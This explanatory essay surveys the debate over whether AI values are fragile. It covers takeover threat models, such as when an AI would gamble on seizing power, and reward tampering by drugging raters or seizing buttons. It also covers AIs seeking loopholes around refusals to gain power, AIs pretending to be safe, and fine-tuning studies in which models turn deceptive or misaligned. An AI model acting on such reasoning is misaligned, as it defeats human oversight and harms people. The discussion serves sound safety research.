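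So the two disagreed partly about what an argument for safety has to show. The track record of successful learning that Shah cited is evidence about how likely a disaster is, but it isn't enough for someone who must decide whether to give an AI irreversible power. Shah himself thought that freezing an AI's learned values and then making it much more capable would be reasonably likely to go badly. He expected AI systems to keep learning, and he preferred ones that try to help people, as a personal assistant does, to ones that guess at human values and then maximize them. Wentworth replied that "helping" depends on equally unclear ideas, such as what it means to want something.

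### The most face-like face

Nate Soares challenged Grace's portraits by asking whether the most face-like image an AI could find would look human, even if the AI knows what a face looks like.

The answer depends on how one looks for it. An image generator like the one behind the portrait website turns a list of random numbers into a picture. When someone took a generator called StyleGAN2-ADA and set all these numbers to zero, their most probable value, it produced a normal human face. A classifier, which judges what an image shows, gives a very different result. When researchers adjust an image until part of a classifier responds as strongly as possible, they often end up with noise and meaningless fine patterns, which produce a stronger response than any photograph.

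An AI that produces typical examples of what people approve of is more like the generator, while one that searches for the highest-scoring plan is more like the search against the classifier. Soares's defenders argued that only the search matters for a powerful AI, because someone who wants an excellent essay isn't looking for the most probable one. A language model's most probable essay might be one word repeated over and over. If people ask an AI for results better than any they have seen, they are asking it to leave the range of typical examples.

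But an agent can want something without searching for whatever most strongly activates its concept of it. People want friends, but they don't look for whatever would most strongly trigger the part of their brain that recognizes friends. An image designed to activate one person's face-recognizing circuitry as much as possible would probably look grotesque too. The noisy images are therefore good evidence of what unlimited search against a fixed judge produces, but poor evidence that the judge has learned a bad concept.

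Grace's comparison of values to faces is also weakened by how good people are at judging faces. They notice at once if a portrait is wrong. Ronny Fernandez, who debated her 2022 essay, pointed out that people are much worse at judging whole worlds or complicated plans. Some plans look wonderful to us but would be awful. An AI that copied human judgement perfectly would recommend those plans too, and people would see no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

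### Are humans dangerous to one another?

If small differences in values ruin everything, people should also fear one another. Carlsmith develops this challenge in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Extremal Goodhart, the usual theoretical argument for fragility, isn't limited to differences between humans and machines.

Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life in experience machines, both of which Yudkowsky considers worthless futures. If they still held those views after careful reflection, they would be paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Even people with very similar moral views can want opposite things at the extremes. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, might prefer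 it to be empty. Carlsmith also wonders whether classical utilitarians would split into groups with slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure, each regarding the others' universe as a waste.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's reflection to wander, because experience corrects false beliefs but not unusual goals. They also expect the first AIs to have tangled, inconsistent motives that could settle in many different ways. Carlsmith notes that both points apply to people too, which casts doubt on the idea that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Taken to its limit, the fragility argument would lead each person to trust only themselves as they are at this exact moment, because even reading a book might change their values. Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith believes this, and Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would produce something far better than paperclips. He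 concludes that anyone who trusts humans but not AIs needs to explain how much similarity is enough.

In a second essay that year, Carlsmith separated two claims. Fragility says that if two agents have slightly different values after reflection, a future optimized intensely for one will be poor for the other. Divergence says that agents who start out slightly different will still differ after they reflect. Either could be true without the other, but ordinary human differences are dangerous only if both are. Without divergence, a wide range of people might reach the same values on reflection, so their initial disagreements would do no lasting harm. Without fragility, people might end up with different values and still be delighted with one another's ideal futures. Carlsmith guesses that small variations on one person would often reach the same values, and he would not be surprised if many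 other people's ideal futures were pretty great by his own standards.

The fragility claim also fails for some kinds of values. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a paperclip maximizer's universe, though the maximizer would rate a universe with only one very poorly. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would have little objection to either universe. An agent that cares even a little about how things go by other people's standards may set aside resources for them, which could be enough if what they want requires few resources.

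Whether an AI would try to take over also depends on how easily it is satisfied. Suppose an AI can get 99% of everything it wants from a small share of the world's resources, and people will reliably give it that share. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, trying makes sense only if the chance of success is above 99%. By contrast, a paperclip maximizer offered one galaxy out of a billion would gamble on any chance of success better than one in a billion. Fragility makes this conflict worse, because an AI with slightly different values may find a future run by people as worthless as people would find a future run by the AI. Carlsmith notes that even for an easily satisfied AI, the last 1% can be reason enough to take over if doing so is easy and almost certain to work.

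He also thinks much of the fear comes from imagining any single agent as dictator of the universe. Human societies use checks and balances to keep anyone from gaining unlimited power, and have never relied on everyone having identical values. But competition among AIs isn't automatically safe. A world divided among paperclip, staple and thumbtack maximizers might be no better than a world of paperclips. Agents with decent values need enough power to protect what they care about.

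### A narrow target

Work from outside the debate about AI challenges Carlsmith's hope that other people's ideal futures would be pretty great. In Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) asked how much of the future's potential value humanity would achieve if it survived. They argue in one of the essays, *No Easy Eutopia*, that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, even by many human standards.

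Moorhouse and MacAskill define value with gambles. Extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1, where "best feasible" means roughly the top 0.01% of how well things could go. A future is worth less than 0.5 if a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than that future for certain. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, war has ended and nature is thriving. Most people would refuse to trade this utopia for a coin flip that could end in extinction, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitive.

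They argue that such a world could still contain a huge moral mistake that its inhabitants don't notice. It might mistreat digital minds, or give them so much political power that distinctively human values disappear. It might also adopt the wrong theory of well-being. Today, health and education improve lives on nearly every theory, so disagreement about which theory is right has little practical effect. But an advanced civilisation could fill its worlds with machines that feel constant bliss and have no friendships, knowledge or independence. This could be close to ideal if pleasure is all that matters, but it could lose almost everything of value if friendship, knowledge and independence matter too.

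Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is 0.02. In their simple model with five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a future that is better than three quarters of the alternatives scores about 0.034. A future in the top 0.1% scores about 0.48, roughly fourteen times as much.

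But much of that loss comes from factors close to zero, like the missing nose in Grace's example. With five factors, the chance that at least one is below 0.1 is about 41%. If all five were 0.9, the product would be 0.59, and it would take seven such factors to bring it below one half. Many small errors can therefore add up, but the model supports fragility most strongly if large errors in single factors are common.

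Another argument concerns scale. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would produce only about one 20-billionth of the value humanity could. How those resources are used also matters, since the best use of a galaxy may be far better than a good one. If it's a hundred times better, putting every galaxy to good use would achieve only 1% of the possible value. People with slightly different ideas of the best use could then find one another's universes almost as disappointing as Carlsmith's rival utilitarians would find each other's.

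Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a limit on how much good the future can contain usually doesn't solve this. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star already achieves half the possible good, and an equal amount of bad does equal harm. A civilisation spread over 10^22 stars would then lose half its value if a single star's worth of its activity were bad. The loss is smaller if one subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. But on that view, adding one happy solar system to a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would create a mostly great future, which they find hard to believe.

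Even if they are right, a narrow target does not imply Yudkowsky's "almost nothing of worth". They measure each future against the best feasible one, which could be unimaginably good. Moorhouse warns in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best need not be barren. Our own world with all its pain removed might score that low. Their argument also gives no special reason to fear an AI with slightly wrong values, because most futures that humans would create without aiming carefully at the best would miss the target too.

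In *Convergence and Compromise*, a companion essay on careful aiming, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that most people will come to share the right values. They think it more plausible that a minority will, and that this minority could get much of what it wants by trading with everyone else. But such bargaining also rewards threats. Someone could threaten to destroy what the minority values, and this could cancel the gains from trade or leave the future worse than if there had been no bargaining.

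## Does the grasp that language models have of human concepts weaken the argument?

An AI might understand what people value without caring about it, as a con artist can. Writers at MIRI used the terms "value identification" and "value specification" for an intermediate step, which is producing a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that understands human values doesn't automatically provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent when people ask about them. Even a perfect function doesn't make an AI want the outcomes that score highest.

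In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, had come close to supplying such a function. He granted that MIRI had never doubted a superintelligence would understand human values. But he said MIRI had expected specification to be hard, mainly because human values are complex. He cited a 2017 talk in which Soares retold a scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares explained that the broom's objective left out many things Mickey cared about.

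Barnett added that GPT-4 gives sensible answers to most ethical questions and usually does what people mean, even if they word the request badly. People can also read its judgements, which he thought made it more useful than an AI whose knowledge of right and wrong nobody can access. He expected that people could soon ask a successor whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

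If Barnett is right, complexity causes much less trouble. Designers would have to make an AI care about the output of a program they already have, rather than about something that takes a long description to state. The instruction "do what this program rates highly" is short however complicated the program is. Barnett concluded only that specifying human values had turned out easier than MIRI had said, and that MIRI should therefore be somewhat more optimistic. He did not claim that GPT-4 itself cares about human values.

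### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what it prefers. The comment *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard compared* uses the world economy to illustrate the difference. Designers who want an AI to know the state of the economy can give it good reasoning and a few basic facts, and it will work out the rest. If they want it to value one particular complicated state of the economy, good reasoning won't be enough, because reasoning alone doesn't make an agent want anything in particular.

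In 2024, Yudkowsky and Barnett continued the argument in the comments on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Yudkowsky granted that a perfect evaluator might simplify some approaches to alignment. But he said that designers can't plug a function directly into an AI, because something physical has to compute it. If a person rates outcomes by pressing a button, the AI may learn that drugging the person or seizing the button also produces high ratings. Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control, since judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it and people can use other AI tools to help check it.

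Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well so early. But he asked exactly how this skill would help people control a superintelligence. One reply to Barnett argued that a short program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this solves the problem. Others answered that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas an AI can consult a built-in language model at every step. This is an advantage, but it doesn't motivate the AI to follow the advice.

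### Everyday judgements and long reflection

Soares's reply bears most directly on fragility. Almost anyone knows to call an ambulance if a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Soares said that the hard part of specification had always been finding concepts that remain good to aim at when something very powerful optimizes for them, not answering questions like this one. He thought that ordinary people can't state such concepts directly either, though careful people could do it indirectly, by asking an AI to work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition.

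As a test, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it comes up with an indirect approach of this kind. He didn't expect the next models to manage it. He also warned against making a language model's picture of human thinking the target for a superintelligence, because subtle flaws in how the model reflects could grow into large differences in what it finally recommends.

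One commenter suggested that by "human values" Barnett meant the judgements people give when asked, which GPT-4 can already supply, while MIRI meant what people would conclude after long reflection, which may require ideas and arguments that nobody has had yet. Barnett replied that the everyday sense is still the one that matters for an AI with a limited task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Yudkowsky had recommended building this kind of AI first. He had written that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and he counted explaining the task safely among the difficulties.

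Barnett seems right about that narrower problem, since people now explain such tasks to language models in ordinary sentences. Human values are still complex. GPT-4 stores its information about them in an enormous number of learned parameters, and nobody has condensed that into a page of code. But training can supply detail that programmers can't write down, so people can now build a system that recognizes good outcomes in ordinary cases despite this complexity.

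Another commenter pointed out that complexity was never essential to the claim that an AI won't acquire human values by luck, since a random draw would almost certainly miss even a fairly simple goal. Where training does control what a system learns, it can evidently teach very complicated functions. The remaining difficulty is getting the AI to use what it has learned as its goal.

Barnett's argument weakens the fragility thesis much less. Suppose a model wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000. People who test it on a few dozen bad plans will probably see no mistakes. But if the errors are independent, an agent that submits 5,000 different bad plans has a 99% chance of getting at least one approved. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but better planners will search harder for those that remain. Leo Gao's experiments with reward models, mentioned earlier, are a small-scale example of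 this. So GPT-4's good answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence about the extreme cases that the thesis depends on.

### Do values change together?

Experiments on language models provide some evidence about whether training can remove one value and leave the rest intact, as in Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model and trained it further on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, a process called fine-tuning. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

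*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found such answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. That suggests the model had learned something about the kind of author who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

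Nadaf looked for this "kind of author" inside a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same text through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the same speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's internal activity were similar across four unrelated fields, overlapping 657 times as much as random patterns would. Nadaf then removed this shared pattern throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared pattern to the original model, without harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

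This is good evidence that one internal structure can drive many kinds of bad behavior, though only in one model. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate that habit from the broader bad behavior. Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs also didn't reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the security course. If anything, the models trained on the course gave more misaligned answers.

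Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to find a model that learned the narrow lesson equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also describe the misalignment as "broad (yet uneven)", and other results support the claim that it is uneven.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on thirteen harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior on topics outside the training material. They scored each change as a share of the room a model had to get worse, so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model always misbehaves. If a model deceived people 60% of the time before training and 77% afterwards, for example, its score would be 0.425. These are the results for four of the models, averaged over the datasets:

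| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Dangerous content | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Nearly every behavior got worse in Ministral, but in Gemma-4-31B deception rose sharply while the other seven behaviors hardly changed, which looks much more like the loss of a single value. These results call for some caution because the models already had high rates of deception before the harmful training. The near-zero result for Qwen may also reflect the fine-tuning method, which adjusted only part of that model's unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once and relied on other language models to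 judge the answers.

Human values therefore seem to be partly linked in these systems. The links make it less likely that training will leave out boredom or sympathy and get everything else right, which supports Grace's forecast that learned values will be roughly human overall. Good training in one area may also improve behavior in others. But the links also mean that a narrow fault in the training data can cause a wide fault in behavior, a case that Grace's picture of small, scattered errors doesn't cover.

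The same research also suggests that a model can understand a value without caring about it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3-70B model that researchers fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then strengthened an internal pattern for honesty that they had taken from the original model. The honesty score rose to between 75% and 79%, depending on the method, and misaligned answers fell by roughly half. The fine-tuned model apparently still had a usable concept of honesty, but its training had changed how much that concept affected its behavior.

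### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies less on fragility than Yudkowsky's early essays did. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that current technology is too crude to produce a near miss in which an AI cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music or freedom. He expects an AI to learn some human values roughly right in the situations it trains on, but he expects that outside those situations, what it likes best will be very different from what its designers hoped. That failure is closer to extremal Goodhart than to a list of values with one item missing.

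The book supports this prediction with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection shaped people's appetites, but it would have been very hard to foresee that people would like ice cream and sucralose, a sweetener with almost no food value. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI will likewise fail to determine what the AI wants once it has more power and more options.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that this argument proves too much. Human descendants will also change through selection and learning, so by the same reasoning they would end up joyless and kill anyone weaker. Hanson doubts that joy is so rare, that an AI's later wants are unrelated to its past training, and that people can influence AIs only at the start. One reply to Hanson compared values to an engine. Random changes to the blueprint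 will ruin the engine, but changes by an engineer who wants it to run may not. This answers Hanson only if AI training is more like random change than like engineering, which is the point in dispute. In *More Was Possible*, another critic, Clara Collier, said the book's biggest weakness was its authors' failure to update their beliefs.

Carlsmith finds a more specific problem with the evolutionary analogy. Selection couldn't make early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. Language models acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers train them to behave well, so that training can give them motives based on those concepts. Carlsmith thinks this makes human-like motives more likely but doesn't guarantee success. This is probably the best reason to believe that understanding human values helps an AI care about them. He adds that people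 who worry when an AI behaves strangely in new situations should be reassured when it behaves well in them.

### Refusals instead of goals

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts the fragility of value for the sake of argument, at least for AIs that optimize the long-term future very hard. He also expects current methods to leave AIs with values that are somewhat wrong. But he says that people can aim for a corrigible AI, which follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and that they don't need to build one to which they could safely hand the universe.

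Carlsmith argues that such refusals can tolerate errors because they apply to actions and not to the state of the world. An AI that wanted to minimize lies would tell one now to prevent five later, whereas an AI that refuses to lie only checks whether the action it is considering is a lie. It uses its concept of lying to sort its options and doesn't search for whatever fits the concept best. Similarly, a system can reliably recognize photographs of cats even though its concept of a cat differs from ours.

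Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI is still safe if the two concepts match whenever it has a chance to seize power. Even where they differ, its behavior may be strange but not catastrophic. He points out that nobody has given an argument for the fragility of corrigibility comparable to the one for the fragility of value.

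The usual objection is that a capable AI will find a way around its refusals. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, and power is useful for almost any such goal. If the AI won't lie, it may look for a way to gain power without lying. If its designers forbid that method too, it may find another that nobody thought to forbid. The seriousness of this problem depends on the number of methods available. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of refusing each method, independently of the others. The chance that it refuses all of them is 95% if there are five methods, but below 1% if there are 500.

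Carlsmith agrees the problem is real, but says it doesn't come from having slightly wrong values, since an AI with perfectly human ideals of honesty could also look for loopholes. He wants developers to close off routes to takeover by working on the AI's surroundings as well as its motives, and to concentrate on moderately capable AIs, which could not take over easily in any case. The AI also has to give refusals enough weight that it won't override them when the stakes are high, but not so much that it becomes too cautious to be useful.

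Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would constantly meet situations radically unlike those in its training. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid such a large jump. They could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at its new level before trusting it with more.

The fine-tuning experiments give this plan mixed support. Domingues and colleagues found that behavior on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks changed least, so some safeguards survive a good deal of bad training. Deception often changed most, and Carlsmith's plan relies heavily on AIs that won't deceive people. None of the tests gave a model a real opportunity to take power. The plan also needs a separate solution for AIs that only pretend to be safe, a possibility that worries Carlsmith a great deal. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to count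 on AIs turning down power when they are smarter than people and have strange motives, and he hopes earlier, weaker AIs will help find a better method before anyone has to do so.
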